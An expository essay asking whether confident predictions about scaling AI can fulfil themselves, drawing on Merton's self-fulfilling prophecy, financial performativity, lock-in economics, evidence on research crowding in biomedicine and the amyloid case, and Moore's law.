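# Can Confident Predictions About Scaling AI Make Themselves True?

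## How a forecast can bring about what it predicts

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science concerned with programs that do things that otherwise take human thought, such as translating a text or proving a theorem. Most leading systems today are neural networks, which are programs built from many simple numerical units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Engineers train a network by repeatedly running examples through it and adjusting the strengths to reduce its errors. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, and it requires spending on chips, electricity and staff. Researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are shared tests with a numerical score. They also tend to work within a research paradigm, a common set of methods, problems and standards of success that newcomers learn as the normal way to work in the field. One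 such paradigm is neural networks, and another is symbolic AI, in which programs reason by manipulating symbols according to explicit rules.

The scaling narrative is the public claim that AI will keep improving mainly through more computing power, more data and larger models. Suppose a laboratory makes a specific version of this claim, predicting that within five years a network trained with a hundred times more compute will do a particular task that no program can do now. Investors believe it and pay for the chips. Graduate students drop other topics and learn to train large networks. Five years later the network exists and does the task. The prediction has come true, but this may be partly because people believed it and acted on it.

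If a laboratory predicts that its method will succeed and the method does, the prediction was right about the outcome. It may have been right regardless of what anyone believed, like an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse, or it may have been right because people believed it. In the second case, an equally persuasive laboratory with a different method might have turned out just as right. Forecasts and fundraising have been linked in this field since it got its name. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, traces the term "artificial intelligence" to 1955, when John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and other US computer scientists used it to present a research program and ask for money to carry it out.

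### Prophecies, theories and markets

The sociologist Robert K. Merton named the general phenomenon in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) and explained it with a parable. In 1932, the Last National Bank is flourishing until a rumor spreads that it is insolvent and depositors line up to withdraw their money. No bank keeps enough cash to repay everybody at once, so each withdrawal weakens the bank, and the longer lines persuade more depositors to join. The bank fails within two days. Merton wrote that a self-fulfilling prophecy starts as "a false definition of the situation" and evokes new behavior that "makes the originally false conception come true".

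The word "originally" matters because Merton says the bank was solvent and would have lasted for years without the rumor. If it had already been bankrupt, the rumor would have been correct. He adds that the prophet will later "cite the actual course of events as proof" of having been right from the start. In a footnote he mentions the opposite case, a "suicidal prophecy" that fails because it changes people's behavior.

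A reflexive forecast is any forecast that changes the outcome it is about, in either direction. A self-fulfilling forecast comes true because people acted on it, and would otherwise have been false. A self-defeating forecast provokes actions that make it false. An accelerating forecast predicts something that would have happened anyway, but belief in the forecast makes it happen sooner. Merton has no term for this last case, which is common with technology.

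Merton contrasts the bank with Halley's comet, whose orbit is unaffected by predictions. A forecast about scaling can resemble both cases. How far a network's errors fall with a given amount of training compute depends on mathematics and data, not on anyone's confidence. Whether anyone assembles that much compute depends on what people believe and are willing to pay for. So "with a hundred times the compute, a network will do this task" is close to a prediction about the comet, while "within five years a network will do this task" also predicts what people will do. It is easy to move from the first claim to the second without noticing the added prediction.

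Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, makes Merton's idea testable. Someone believes that a thing has a certain property and acts on the belief, and the action gives the thing that property. For example, a teacher thinks a student is gifted and teaches her better, so she does well. The test is whether the student would have done worse if the teacher had thought her mediocre. If not, the belief did not cause her success. Biggs also requires that at least some of the people involved misunderstand the cause. British drivers keep left because other British drivers do, but they know this, so he does not count it as a self-fulfilling prophecy. By that standard, a laboratory that announces a plan, raises money for it and carries it out has not made one either, because everyone involved knows that the money made the plan possible. Onlookers could still make a milder mistake, which seems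 more relevant here, by crediting the method with what the spending achieved.

The evidence Biggs collects shows that beliefs affect outcomes, though often less than the parables suggest. Merton's example of bank runs holds up poorly. Runs did force sound American banks to suspend withdrawals, but studies of the 1930s, including the Chicago panic of 1932, found that the banks that failed already differed in their fundamentals from those that survived. Biggs also describes an experiment in which Matthew Salganik and Duncan Watts reversed the displayed popularity of songs on a download site. The worst songs gained listeners and the best lost them, but over time the very best climbed back because their quality counteracted the false belief. That result may not carry over to research, because a listener can try an unpopular song in a few minutes, whereas trying an unpopular research approach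 takes years of somebody's career.

A closer parallel to technical forecasting comes from the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who studied what happens when traders adopt theories of finance. In *Is Economics Performative?*, MacKenzie (2006) states the general thesis that economics does more than describe an outside reality. Healy (2006) describes the grades of this effect in *The Scottish Verdict*, a review of MacKenzie's book *An Engine, Not a Camera*. In the weakest grade, market participants merely use a theory. In a stronger grade, using the theory changes what happens. In the strongest, which MacKenzie calls "Barnesian" after the sociologist Barry Barnes, using the theory makes the market behave more like the theory. He uses the term "counterperformativity" for the reverse, in which using the theory makes the market behave less like it.

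His main example is the Black–Scholes–Merton formula for pricing options, which are contracts giving the right to buy or sell something later at a fixed price. (This Merton is the economist Robert C. Merton, the sociologist's son.) MacKenzie and Millo (2003), in *Constructing a market, performing theory*, studied the Chicago exchange where these contracts traded. Markets changed in ways that made the formula's assumptions more accurate, and traders used it to look for mispriced contracts, which pushed prices toward what it implied. MacKenzie and Millo concluded that the formula's empirical success did not come from discovering price patterns that already existed.

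Other theories in the same book did not become more accurate because people used them. Analysts adopted the capital asset pricing model, a formula for the return a stock ought to earn, and its central quantity, beta, became an everyday investing term. But according to Healy, using the model never improved its fit with the data. MacKenzie rejects the "crude claim" that any arbitrary formula could have made itself true if people with enough authority had proposed it. Belief in a forecast about scaling could therefore help make it true only if something about the approach is already right.

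### From belief to result

A forecast about a research approach has further to travel than a rumor about a bank. For it to fulfill itself at the expense of other approaches, four links have to hold:

1. People who control money, labor or hardware believe the forecast.
2. Because they believe it, they move those resources to the approach.
3. The added resources produce the predicted results.
4. Rival approaches weaken because the resources went elsewhere.

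Any of these steps can fail. Publishing a forecast does not guarantee that anyone will believe it. *The modes of performativity* (Unal, Polillo and colleagues, 2025), a literature review that MacKenzie co-wrote, lists what a description needs in order to reshape its subject: credibility and authority, proponents whom others regard as legitimate, and a receptive setting. A famous laboratory has these and an unknown one mostly does not, whatever the merits of their methods. Investors who believe a forecast may also have invested for another reason, such as a working demonstration or a profitable product. Moore's law, the forecast of steady growth in the number of components on a chip, is a useful comparison because companies openly planned around it.

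The results that count in judging a forecast about AI are capabilities that someone can test, because financial returns can confirm investors' belief that they will make money without showing that the technology has improved. Biggs discusses Charles Ponzi, who in 1920 promised investors in Boston a 50 percent return in 45 days from trading postal coupons. Ponzi never attempted the trade and paid early investors out of later deposits. Those investors told their friends that the scheme worked, and deposits quadrupled every month. A rising valuation could similarly reassure investors in an AI company even if its systems did not improve.

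A rival approach may be weak because it is a bad idea, or it may only look weak because few people have worked on it, in which case its worth is unknown. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) use the phrase "goal lottery" for cases in which luck or incentives lead a field to adopt goals without good scientific, engineering or social reasons. They cite the argument that neural networks returned in the 2010s partly because chips good at parallel processing, which suited them, had become widely available. They also count the pursuit of top benchmark scores as an example, since careers and funding reward it even where the scores are weak evidence of performance in real use. These arguments concern how a field can favor an approach for poor reasons, and they do not establish that any particular neglected approach should have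 been chosen instead.

A forecast can also fulfill itself without harming rival approaches if it brings in money from outside the field. This is one reason to separate the absolute claim that scaling will produce better systems from the comparative claim that scaling is the best way to produce them. Supporters of scaling can easily confuse the two.

Anyone with the budget can test the absolute claim, that larger networks do better, by training one. If it does no better, the result counts against the claim. Testing the comparative claim, that scaling beats rival approaches, would require knowing what the rivals would have achieved with the same money, people and years, and nobody runs that experiment at full size. Observers see only a well-funded approach beside a poorly funded one, and the gap between them then looks like support for the decisions that created it. If a rival does well in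 a small trial, a supporter of scaling can answer that the result would not hold in a large system, or can add the rival's best idea to a large network and count the improvement as a success for scale. Sometimes those answers will be correct, but a supporter can give them even when they are wrong.

People whose favorite approach lost can likewise always say that it would have won with proper funding, and that claim is just as hard to test. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis make this point about technology in general (Liebowitz and Margolis (1995), in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*). They consider the suggestion that the world would have done better to develop electric cars from about 1900, since a century of work on batteries might have made electric cars better than gasoline ones. To evaluate it, one would need to know what people would have learned from research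 they never did. Liebowitz and Margolis conclude that no real example can demonstrate such a claim and that nothing can disprove it. More limited evidence is still useful, such as trials that give two approaches equal resources, or the record of what a neglected approach achieved once it was funded.

### Two approaches and a hundred researchers

A little arithmetic shows how a true forecast and a bad choice can go together. Suppose 100 researchers divide themselves between approach A and approach B. Each approach has a promise, a number that nobody can observe directly, and its progress over a year equals its promise times the square root of the number of people working on it:

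progress = promise × √researchers

The square root represents diminishing returns, so four times as many people make only twice as much progress. Suppose A has a promise of 1 and B has a promise of 1.2, which makes B the better approach.

| Researchers on A / on B | Progress on A | Progress on B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 7.1 | 8.5 |
| 90 / 10 | 9.5 | 3.8 |
| 10 / 90 | 3.2 | 11.4 |

Now suppose someone influential forecasts that A will reach 9 within the year. If the researchers ignore the forecast and split evenly, A reaches 7.1 and the forecast is false. If 90 of them believe it and work on A, A reaches 9.5 and the forecast is true, so it is self-fulfilling in the full sense. A's result is also two and a half times B's, so anyone who judges by results will conclude that the 90 chose well. But if the same 90 had worked on B, the field would have reached 11.4.

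A has nine times as many researchers as B, and the square root of nine is three, so B would have to be more than three times as promising as A to look better on total results. Dividing results by headcount does not solve the problem, because diminishing returns always make a small group look productive. At 90/10, B produces 0.38 per researcher and A only 0.11, but B would lead on that measure with anything above a third of A's promise. If B's promise is between a third of A's and three times A's, A leads on total results and B leads on results per researcher. An observer who knew the square-root rule could work back to the true promises, but nobody knows the rule for real research.

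Even in this toy world, belief cannot make every forecast come true. If A's promise is only 0.2, 90 researchers bring A to just 1.9, and the forecast fails despite the money. If A's promise is 1, A cannot pass 10 even with all 100 people working on it, so a forecast of 11 fails regardless of what anyone believes. We can therefore learn something from a fulfilled forecast. If 90 people got A to 9, its promise must be at least 0.95. That supports the absolute claim about A, but we know no more about B's promise than before.

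The deadline also matters. If the prediction drops "within the year" and progress adds up over time, A reaches 9 after about 15 months with 50 people and about 11 months with 90. Belief then only brings the result forward by about four months, so the same prediction becomes an accelerating forecast. Much of the disagreement about whether a forecast "made itself true" may arise because some people are judging the event and others its date.

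The forecast can distort the comparison without taking anyone away from B. Suppose 50 researchers stay on B and the excitement brings 40 newcomers to A, which now has 90. B still reaches 8.5, as it would have anyway, but A reaches 9.5 and looks better even though it is the worse approach.

The next year's split depends on how researchers respond to results. If they divide in proportion to the progress each approach made last year, a 90/10 split corrects itself. A's share falls to 71 percent, then 57, then 49, and settles at about 41. If they all move to whichever approach scored highest, A gets every researcher and B disappears for good. So under diminishing returns, an error lasts only if researchers overreact to results.

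The model omits a lot, including chips and money. Some methods may show nothing below a certain size of experiment, in which case ten researchers on B would produce close to zero instead of 3.8. The model treats researchers as interchangeable and the two approaches as separate, when in practice people carry ideas and tools between them. It keeps each approach's promise fixed, although real approaches can unexpectedly become less or more productive. Perhaps most important, it assumes that each extra person on an approach adds less than the one before. If work on an approach makes further work on it easier, the correction just described can fail.

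### Lock-in and the dispute over it

The economist W. Brian Arthur analyzed that possibility. In Arthur (1983), *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, two new technologies compete to replace an old one. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and each takes whatever pays best at that moment and keeps it. The payoff to either technology rises with the number of earlier adopters, because use brings experience and experience brings improvement. At first people follow their own tastes. But suppose a buyer inclined toward B values B's basic features at *b* and A's at *a*, and gains *s* from each earlier adopter of whichever technology she picks. She will choose A anyway once

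(adopters of A) − (adopters of B) > (*b* − *a*) / *s*

and so will every buyer after her. A chance run of early A-buyers can carry the market past that line, and it never comes back. Arthur draws out the consequences: the winner may be the worse technology, modest subsidies cannot reverse the outcome, and an observer who knows everyone's preferences still cannot predict it, because small early accidents do not average out. With diminishing returns none of this happens, and the two technologies share the market.

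In this version, buyers do not care what later buyers will do, so forecasts have no effect. The published paper, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), considers buyers who do care, and finds that rational expectations about other people's future choices can make lock-in more likely. If I expect everyone to end up on A, and A improves with use, then I have a reason to choose A today. A widely believed forecast can supply that expectation before A has any lead. The parallel in research would be the software, trained students, specialized chips and benchmarks that accumulate around a popular approach and make the next project on it cheaper. Lock-in here means that switching to another approach costs too much, even if it would be better in the long run.

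Liebowitz and Margolis accept that early choices persist but deny that this usually does harm. The persistent choice may be as good as any other, or people may regret it but could not have known better when they made it. They see a real failure, which they call third-degree path dependence, only when people failed to take a better option that was both knowable and feasible. They think this is rare, because anyone who knows of a better option can make money by moving people to it. They rework one of Arthur's examples, in which the first adopter gets 10 from A and only 4 from B, although B is worth more than A once enough people have joined. Suppose A and B are sites for firms, each with a single landowner, and 100 firms will eventually come. B's owner could profitably spend up to 2,090 on attracting early arrivals and A's owner only 1,450, so B, the better site, would win the bidding.

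Liebowitz and Margolis use the video recorder as their historical case. Sony's Betamax went on sale in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. The rival VHS format used a larger cassette with a longer recording time, and it was outselling Beta within months of its American launch in 1977. By 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted VHS, so Sony's head start had not locked the market into Betamax. Liebowitz and Margolis say they know of no convincingly documented case in which a market sustained an error that someone could have remedied.

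Some of this carries over to AI research, because private companies do much of the work, and an investor who knew of a cheaper way to build capable systems would have every reason to fund it. But the argument assumes that somebody knows which alternative is better, and nobody knows the worth of an approach that hasn't been tested. The landowner in the example also profits as the site grows, whereas someone who discovers a general idea about learning often cannot keep competitors from using it. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) limit their verdict to private markets and add that "in nonmarket contexts less is known", which would cover universities and government grants.

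Liebowitz and Margolis also discuss a model by the economist Robin Cowan that is closer to research than the keyboard or cassette examples. In Cowan's model, each trial of a technology both improves it and reveals something about how good it is. Individual users have little reason to run trials whose lessons benefit everyone, so they can settle too early on the wrong technology. A planner who counted those benefits might keep experimenting. Liebowitz and Margolis concede that this error would be remediable, at least in principle. I think any strong theoretical case for worrying about neglected approaches in AI has to look like this one, where the problem is too little testing rather than everyone foolishly ignoring a method known to be better.

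Railway gauge, the distance between the rails, is one example of how this feedback works in practice. According to *Path Dependence*, an economic-history encyclopedia article, new railways nearly always adopted the gauge of the lines they connected to, even when their engineers favored another. Klein (2010), in *Lock-In, Path Dependence, and Efficiency*, quotes Dan Bogart's review of Douglas Puffert's history of the subject. According to Bogart, railway builders lacked the perfect foresight that the most extreme version of Liebowitz and Margolis's critique requires, but they understood the feedback and tried to manipulate early adoption to lock in the gauge they preferred. He considered it an open question whether the gauges that won were efficient choices.

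## How researchers choose topics and what crowding does to a field

Crowding happens when researchers choose the same topics or methods because others do, or because they are rewarded for it. It can be studied in detail because scientists leave records in the form of papers, citations and grants. The best evidence comes from biomedicine, where the US National Library of Medicine labels papers with the chemicals they concern, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, records who applied for which grants.

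### Why familiar questions get most of the work

In *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2013), Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans used about 6.5 million of these labeled papers to map chemical knowledge. Each chemical is a point on the map, and two chemicals are linked when the same paper concerns both. A later paper can repeat a published link, add a new link between known chemicals, or introduce a chemical that is new to the map. Between 1983 and 2008, 85.8 percent of the links in published papers were repeats, 12.4 percent were new links between known chemicals, and 1.8 percent involved a new chemical. These shares barely changed, even though the number of unexplored links for every known one rose from 22 in 1983 to 188 by 2008. Most unexplored links are probably worthless, but Foster and colleagues argue that scientists were passing up good opportunities.

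Foster and colleagues also compared the citations that safe and risky papers received in the three years after publication. Papers with only repeated links averaged 8.38 citations, papers with a new link 11.00, and papers with a new chemical 12.90. Since 8.38 divided by 12.90 is 0.65, a chemist who cares only about citations should try a new chemical if the project is at least 65 percent as likely to get published as a safe one. Foster and colleagues think the real odds are lower, so that risky projects earn fewer citations on average, but this is their judgment, because their data did not include failed projects. They found that winners of 137 scientific prizes had taken such risks more often than other scientists, so the hope of exceptional success may explain why anyone takes them.

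Caution that makes sense for each scientist can still slow a field. Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues, in *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery*, compared how biomedical scientists explore a similar map of linked molecules with more efficient strategies. Ball's *Scientists are playing it too safe when choosing topics for investigation* explains that their model describes a strategy with five numbers, such as how strongly researchers prefer molecules that already have many links. A strategy is efficient if it takes few experiments to find a given share of the links known today. The team tried thousands of strategies on a supercomputer, according to UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015). Real research became more conservative as fields matured, while the efficient strategies became riskier. Publishing failed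 experiments also sped up discovery, because other scientists then avoided repeating them.

The simulation scores strategies by how fast they find links that scientists eventually found, so it can't value anything nobody ever looked for, which limits its use in arguments about neglected approaches. The advice to take more risks later also depends on what researchers are searching for. In *Scientific discovery in a model-centric framework*, simulated scientists search for a true model rather than for links, and exploration arguably matters most at the beginning. Once they are close to the truth, confirming results may be a better use of limited resources.

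Researchers' preference for familiar subjects doesn't necessarily keep the same subjects dominant. He and Zhang (2009), in *On the Growth of Scientific Knowledge*, traced three decades of discoveries about how genes and proteins interact in baker's yeast. Researchers preferred familiar subjects, which slowed innovation, but the most connected subjects were replaced much more often than chance would predict. Biomedical researchers' tendency to repeat known work is well documented, but permanent lock-in to particular topics is not.

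### What happens when a star scientist dies

Researchers may also avoid a topic because an eminent scientist already dominates it. Comparing fields with and without such a scientist wouldn't show whether this happens, because eminent scientists may choose fields that are already thriving. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) avoids this problem by studying 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. It uses an algorithm that matches papers by content to define 3,076 small subfields around these scientists' recent work, and compares them with 31,142 similar subfields whose eminent scientists were still alive.

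After a death, the star's former collaborators published 20.7 percent fewer papers in the subfield than expected from the comparison group, and everyone else published 8.6 percent more. Total output rose by about 5 percent, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. The deaths therefore had a clearer effect on who worked in a subfield than on how much they published.

After the deaths, the number of papers by non-collaborators that ranked in the top 1 percent of all biomedical papers by citations rose by about 38 percent, while the number in the bottom quarter hardly changed. Most of the growth came from scientists who had done little or no work in the subfield before. They addressed its central questions but tended to draw on newer work from outside it. Their papers seldom overturned the subfield's accepted views.

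Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had directly blocked anyone. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on NIH grant panels and another three edited journals. Outsiders seem to have stayed away because they didn't want to compete with someone so prominent. After a star died, outsiders' papers increased by about 13 percent where the star had an above-average citation record and roughly 4 percent elsewhere. The increase also looked smaller where the star's collaborators controlled more of the funding or formed a tight group, although many of those differences were statistically weak.

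This is probably the best causal evidence that prominence can keep good work out of a field. But we don't know what the outsiders who moved into these subfields would have achieved if they had continued their earlier work, so the gain to biomedicine as a whole could be smaller than the gain to the subfields that lost a star.

Famous papers may have a similar effect on a larger scale. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, found that as a field publishes more papers each year, citations go disproportionately to papers that are already well cited. The list of most-cited papers changes less, and new papers are less likely to break into it. ZME Science's *There are more studies than ever but innovation is lagging* gives the figures for electrical engineering. When the field published about 10,000 papers a year, the top 1 percent received around 9 percent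 of citations and the bottom half received 44 percent. At more than 100,000 papers a year, those shares were almost 17 percent and 20 percent.

One explanation is that readers with too much to read rely on papers everybody knows. But fields also get older as they get bigger. A young field might try many directions, find a productive one and grow because of it, in which case the stable list of famous papers would be a sign of success. Chu and Evans concede in their supplement that they cannot rule this out. *The decline in the concentration of citations, 1900-2007* (2008) had reached a different conclusion about citations overall, finding that a growing share of papers received at least one citation and that citations had become less concentrated in most areas. The two studies use different measures and divide science differently, so the tendency of large fields to crowd around a few papers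 is plausible but less certain than the result about star scientists.

### The price of changing a scientist's direction

For a forecast to affect a field, believers have to move labor as well as money. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) measured how NIH applicants responded when the agency offered money for research on specified topics. Scientists did change direction, but even a small change required a lot of money. A Marginal Revolution blog post, *The elasticity of science* (2018), quotes an earlier draft's estimate that changing a scientist's direction by one standard deviation took four times the funding, or about $1 million more per year. The draft describes a change of that size as a small difference in substance.

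The high price makes sense because scientists who change topics lose the benefit of what they know. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The pivot penalty in research*, examined millions of papers and patents and found that new work had less impact the further researchers moved from their earlier work, and that this penalty had grown over five decades. *Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026) also warns that funding which temporarily pulls researchers away from familiar areas could produce less influential research. However, Myers found that targeted calls attracted more productive scientists, which may more than offset the extra cost.

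These results suggest that a popular forecast changes a field mainly through scientists who already work close to the favored topic and people with little to give up, such as new students. They are also evidence against a sudden, large-scale switch by senior researchers, at least in medicine.

Larger grants without a specified topic seem to do even less to change direction. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked professors at major US research institutions how they would respond to a hypothetical grant of randomly varied size and length. Realistic changes of 15 to 30 percent altered the chance of choosing a given strategy, such as taking on riskier projects, by only 1 to 2 percentage points. Larger grants made researchers more inclined to expand their existing work than to explore. These were survey answers, so actual behavior could differ. *Evolution of funding for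 collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (2023) compared European Union and NIH programs and found that funders changed how projects were described more than what the resulting papers contained. Some researchers who appear to follow the money may therefore just be relabeling their work.

Researchers can also respond to signals that bring them no money. *Scientific Prizes and the Extraordinary Growth of Scientific Topics* (2020) matched topics associated with a prize to similar topics without one. The prizewinning topics began to grow unusually fast in the first year after the award. Among the 2,853 that had NIH support, funding was the same before and after the prize, so a change in funding doesn't explain the growth. A prize resembles a forecast by respected people that a topic has a future. But prize committees, like other forecasters, may have recognized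 topics that were about to grow quickly anyway.

*Science under Threat?* (2026) studied a recent case of discouragement, in which the US government flagged certain words in federal grant documents and agency communications. Economists then used those words less in their working papers, even in papers that acknowledged no federal funding. The restriction didn't apply to those papers, and the government funds little economics research directly, so the study attributes the change to self-censorship. Word counts alone don't show whether economists dropped a topic or renamed it.

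Nautilus describes research by Lixia Yao and colleagues, who found that past allocations influence US biomedical spending "far more" than current health needs do. If a burst of enthusiasm raises a topic's budget, the larger budget may outlast the enthusiasm.

### When a community should split up

Crowding is only a problem if a different division of labor would work better. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher pointed out that a community may want some scientists to work on a method that everyone, including those scientists, considers less promising.

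Suppose ten laboratories are looking for the same cure and can use method A or method B. If *n* laboratories work on a method, its chance of success is

chance of success = ceiling × *n* / (*n* + 2)

with a ceiling of 80 percent for A and 40 percent for B. If all ten choose A, they find the cure with a probability of 67 percent. If seven choose A and three choose B, A's chance drops to 62 percent and B's rises to 24 percent. Assuming the two methods succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 71 percent. Unlike in the earlier model of two approaches, where the question was how much progress the field made in total, here one success is enough, so the weaker method is useful as insurance.

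Laboratories that only want to use the best method will all choose A. Kitcher argues that ambition can correct this. If the laboratories on a successful method share the credit equally, a laboratory that joins nine others on A can expect a tenth of 67 percent, or 6.7 percent of a prize. Alone on B, it can expect 13.3 percent. Some laboratories will therefore switch to B out of self-interest. In this example, the switching stops once two or three have moved, which is also about the best split for the community.

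That good result depends on rewards going to whoever solves the problem. If employers and funders reward people for working on the popular method whether or not it succeeds, nobody gains by moving to B. The citation figures from Foster and colleagues suggest that biomedicine does reward unusual work more, but perhaps not by enough.

Kitcher's laboratories know how promising each method is. The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied communities that have to find out, most notably in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007). His result is that scientists who share everything can settle too early on the worse option. An example with ten laboratories shows how:

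1. Treatment A is known to help 50 percent of patients. Treatment B helps either 55 percent or 45 percent, and nobody knows which. In fact it is 55 percent, so B is better.
2. Every laboratory starts out 60 percent confident in B, so each gives it to ten patients.
3. If the laboratories pool their results, they see 100 patients. With 48 or fewer successes, the correct statistical update takes all ten below 50 percent confidence. Bad luck of this size has a probability of about 10 percent.
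4. All ten then return to A. Since nobody is testing B any longer, no new evidence can correct the mistake.

If each laboratory sees only its own ten patients, it gives up on B after three or fewer successes, which also has a probability of about 10 percent. But the chance that all ten laboratories give up in the same round is less than one in a billion. Those that keep testing B collect more evidence, and those that quit can return to B if some of that evidence reaches them. Zollman found that communities in which each scientist heard from only a few others reached the right answer more often than fully connected ones, but more slowly.

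He later applied the idea to stomach ulcers. In 1954 the physician E. D. Palmer reported finding no bacteria in samples from more than a thousand patients. His result persuaded almost all researchers to stop investigating whether bacteria caused ulcers. In the 1980s Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed that they usually do.

Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor challenged how general this is in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017). They varied the size of the community, the amount of data each scientist collects and the difference between the options. Limited communication helped only in a narrow range, where communities were small, data were scarce and the options were hard to tell apart. If each of the ten laboratories treats 100 patients instead of ten, for example, the chance that pooled results mislead everyone in the first round falls from about one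 in ten to about one in 2,000. Sharing everything then adds little risk and saves time. Their results don't rule out communities settling too early, but they show that one needs to know how strong a community's evidence is before recommending that its members talk less.

An experiment with real people also suggests that slower sharing helps, though on a different sort of problem. Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, ran 16 data-science competitions and varied how efficiently information could travel among participants. Groups with less efficient networks consistently found better solutions. Participants adopted someone else's solution only if it was better than their own, so in a well-connected group a decent early answer could spread to everyone before anyone found a better one.

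### Alzheimer's disease and the amyloid hypothesis

Alzheimer's research is the most familiar case in which scientists complain that a dominant theory has crowded out its rivals. People with the disease have clumps of a protein fragment called beta-amyloid in their brains. In 1992 John Hardy and Gerald Higgins proposed that the buildup of amyloid starts the disease and that the other damage follows from it. They had good reason to think so, since some families with early Alzheimer's carry mutations that affect how the body makes amyloid.

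In 2019, the journalist Sharon Begley reported in the health publication STAT that researchers blamed believers in the amyloid hypothesis of Alzheimer's disease for delaying a treatment by years. The researchers said these believers had used their influence over grants, journals and companies to hold back other ideas. Some had struggled to publish or get funding for work on alternatives such as infection and inflammation. By 2019, a long series of drugs aimed at amyloid had failed.

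Amyloid did receive more attention than any other target, but its share depends on what one counts. Jeffrey Cummings and colleagues, who review the drugs in Alzheimer's trials every year, found in 2019 that about 40 percent of the drugs meant to alter the course of the disease acted at least partly on amyloid. *History and progress of hypotheses and clinical trials for Alzheimer's disease* (Liu et al., 2019) counted trials of all types and reported that about 22 percent targeted amyloid, slightly more than targeted the brain's chemical messengers. Both figures show that amyloid had many competitors, but they leave out proposals that funders rejected and ideas that researchers never proposed because they expected rejection.

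Then two antibodies that remove amyloid slowed the disease in large trials. Van Dyck and colleagues (2023), in *Lecanemab in Early Alzheimer's Disease*, followed 1,795 people for 18 months. On an 18-point scale of impairment, patients on lecanemab worsened by 1.21 points and patients on the placebo by 1.66, so the decline was 27 percent smaller with the drug. About one in eight patients on lecanemab had brain swelling visible on scans, usually without symptoms. Sims and colleagues (2023) tested donanemab in 1,736 people and, using a different scale, reported a slowdown of about 35 percent among those at an earlier stage of the disease. Brain swelling was more common with donanemab than with lecanemab.

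Defenders of the amyloid hypothesis think these trials vindicate it. They argue that earlier drugs failed because they removed too little amyloid or reached patients too late, and that researchers were right to persist. Critics respond that patients and families might not notice the 0.45-point difference, which took three decades and billions of dollars to achieve. They add that if amyloid drives the disease, clearing most of it should have helped more.

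Both sides can cite the trials because the results support the claim that removing amyloid does something useful, which many critics had doubted, but do not test whether amyloid was the best target. In November 2025 the drug company Novo Nordisk reported that one rival treatment had failed to slow Alzheimer's in two full-scale trials with about 3,800 participants. The treatment was semaglutide, a diabetes and obesity drug that some researchers hoped would protect the brain. Its failure weakens the idea that any well-funded alternative would have done better, but provides little evidence about infection or other causes that the drug does not target.

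Amyloid research was at most partly a self-fulfilling forecast, because confidence and money could not make the earlier drugs work. Belief did keep companies running trials until two of them succeeded, so it may have brought those results forward. It is unknown whether it also delayed something better, and the evidence that it did is mostly testimony from people whose ideas lost out.

### How far the evidence carries over to AI

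Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to sciences organized differently, such as particle physics, where expensive equipment brings researchers together in a few huge teams. Training the largest AI systems looks more like particle physics than like work in small biology laboratories. Outsiders with good ideas can enter a biomedical field after a leading figure dies, but in AI they may still lack the chips to test those ideas on large neural networks. Leading researchers' reputations could deter outsiders in AI too, but the size of that effect can't be inferred from the biomedical results.

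Redirecting people might be easier in AI than in biology. A biologist who changes topics may need new equipment, new cell lines and years of background knowledge. AI researchers can often keep the same software and chips, and companies can assign employees to a project instead of attracting them with grants. Myers's figure of $1 million a year is therefore a poor guide to what a technology company would have to spend, and may well be too high.

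The models are easier to apply to AI research, because their assumptions can be checked against how AI researchers work. Cheap experiments with thousands of test questions provide plenty of data, so under the conditions Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor describe, researchers who share everything should rarely abandon a better method by accident. But the largest training runs cost so much that a laboratory may try an unfamiliar method only once or twice at full size, and one disappointing run could persuade everybody else not to try it. Premature agreement is therefore a more serious risk for methods whose advantage appears only in very expensive runs.

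## Moore's law as an industry timetable

Moore's law, the prediction that the number of components on a chip will keep doubling at regular intervals, is probably the best-documented case of a technical forecast affecting its own outcome.

### An extrapolation from five points

A chip, or integrated circuit, carries many electronic components, mostly transistors, on one piece of silicon. In 1965 the magazine *Electronics* asked Gordon Moore, who ran research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, to predict the industry's next ten years. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, reasoned that putting more components in one package made each of them cheaper, because packaging was then the main expense. But larger circuits were more likely to contain a defect, and beyond a certain size the ruined chips cost more than the extra components saved. The cheapest size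 was about 50 components, and it had been doubling every year.

According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Moore based that rate on a line through only five points, from 1959 to 1964. The line started with a single transistor in 1959 and reached 64 components in 1965, after six doublings. Ten more doublings would give about 65,000 in 1975. Moore thought engineers could reach that number without any fundamental research.

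The most complex chips of the next decade stayed close to the line. In 1975 Moore, by then at Intel, worked out where the growth had come from. *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends* (Flamm, 2004) reports that chips had become 20 times larger and that smaller features allowed components to be packed 32 times more densely. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what Moore called "cleverness", such as layouts that wasted less space. Moore believed that engineers had nearly run out of clever layouts, so he predicted that doubling would slow to once every two years by about 1980.

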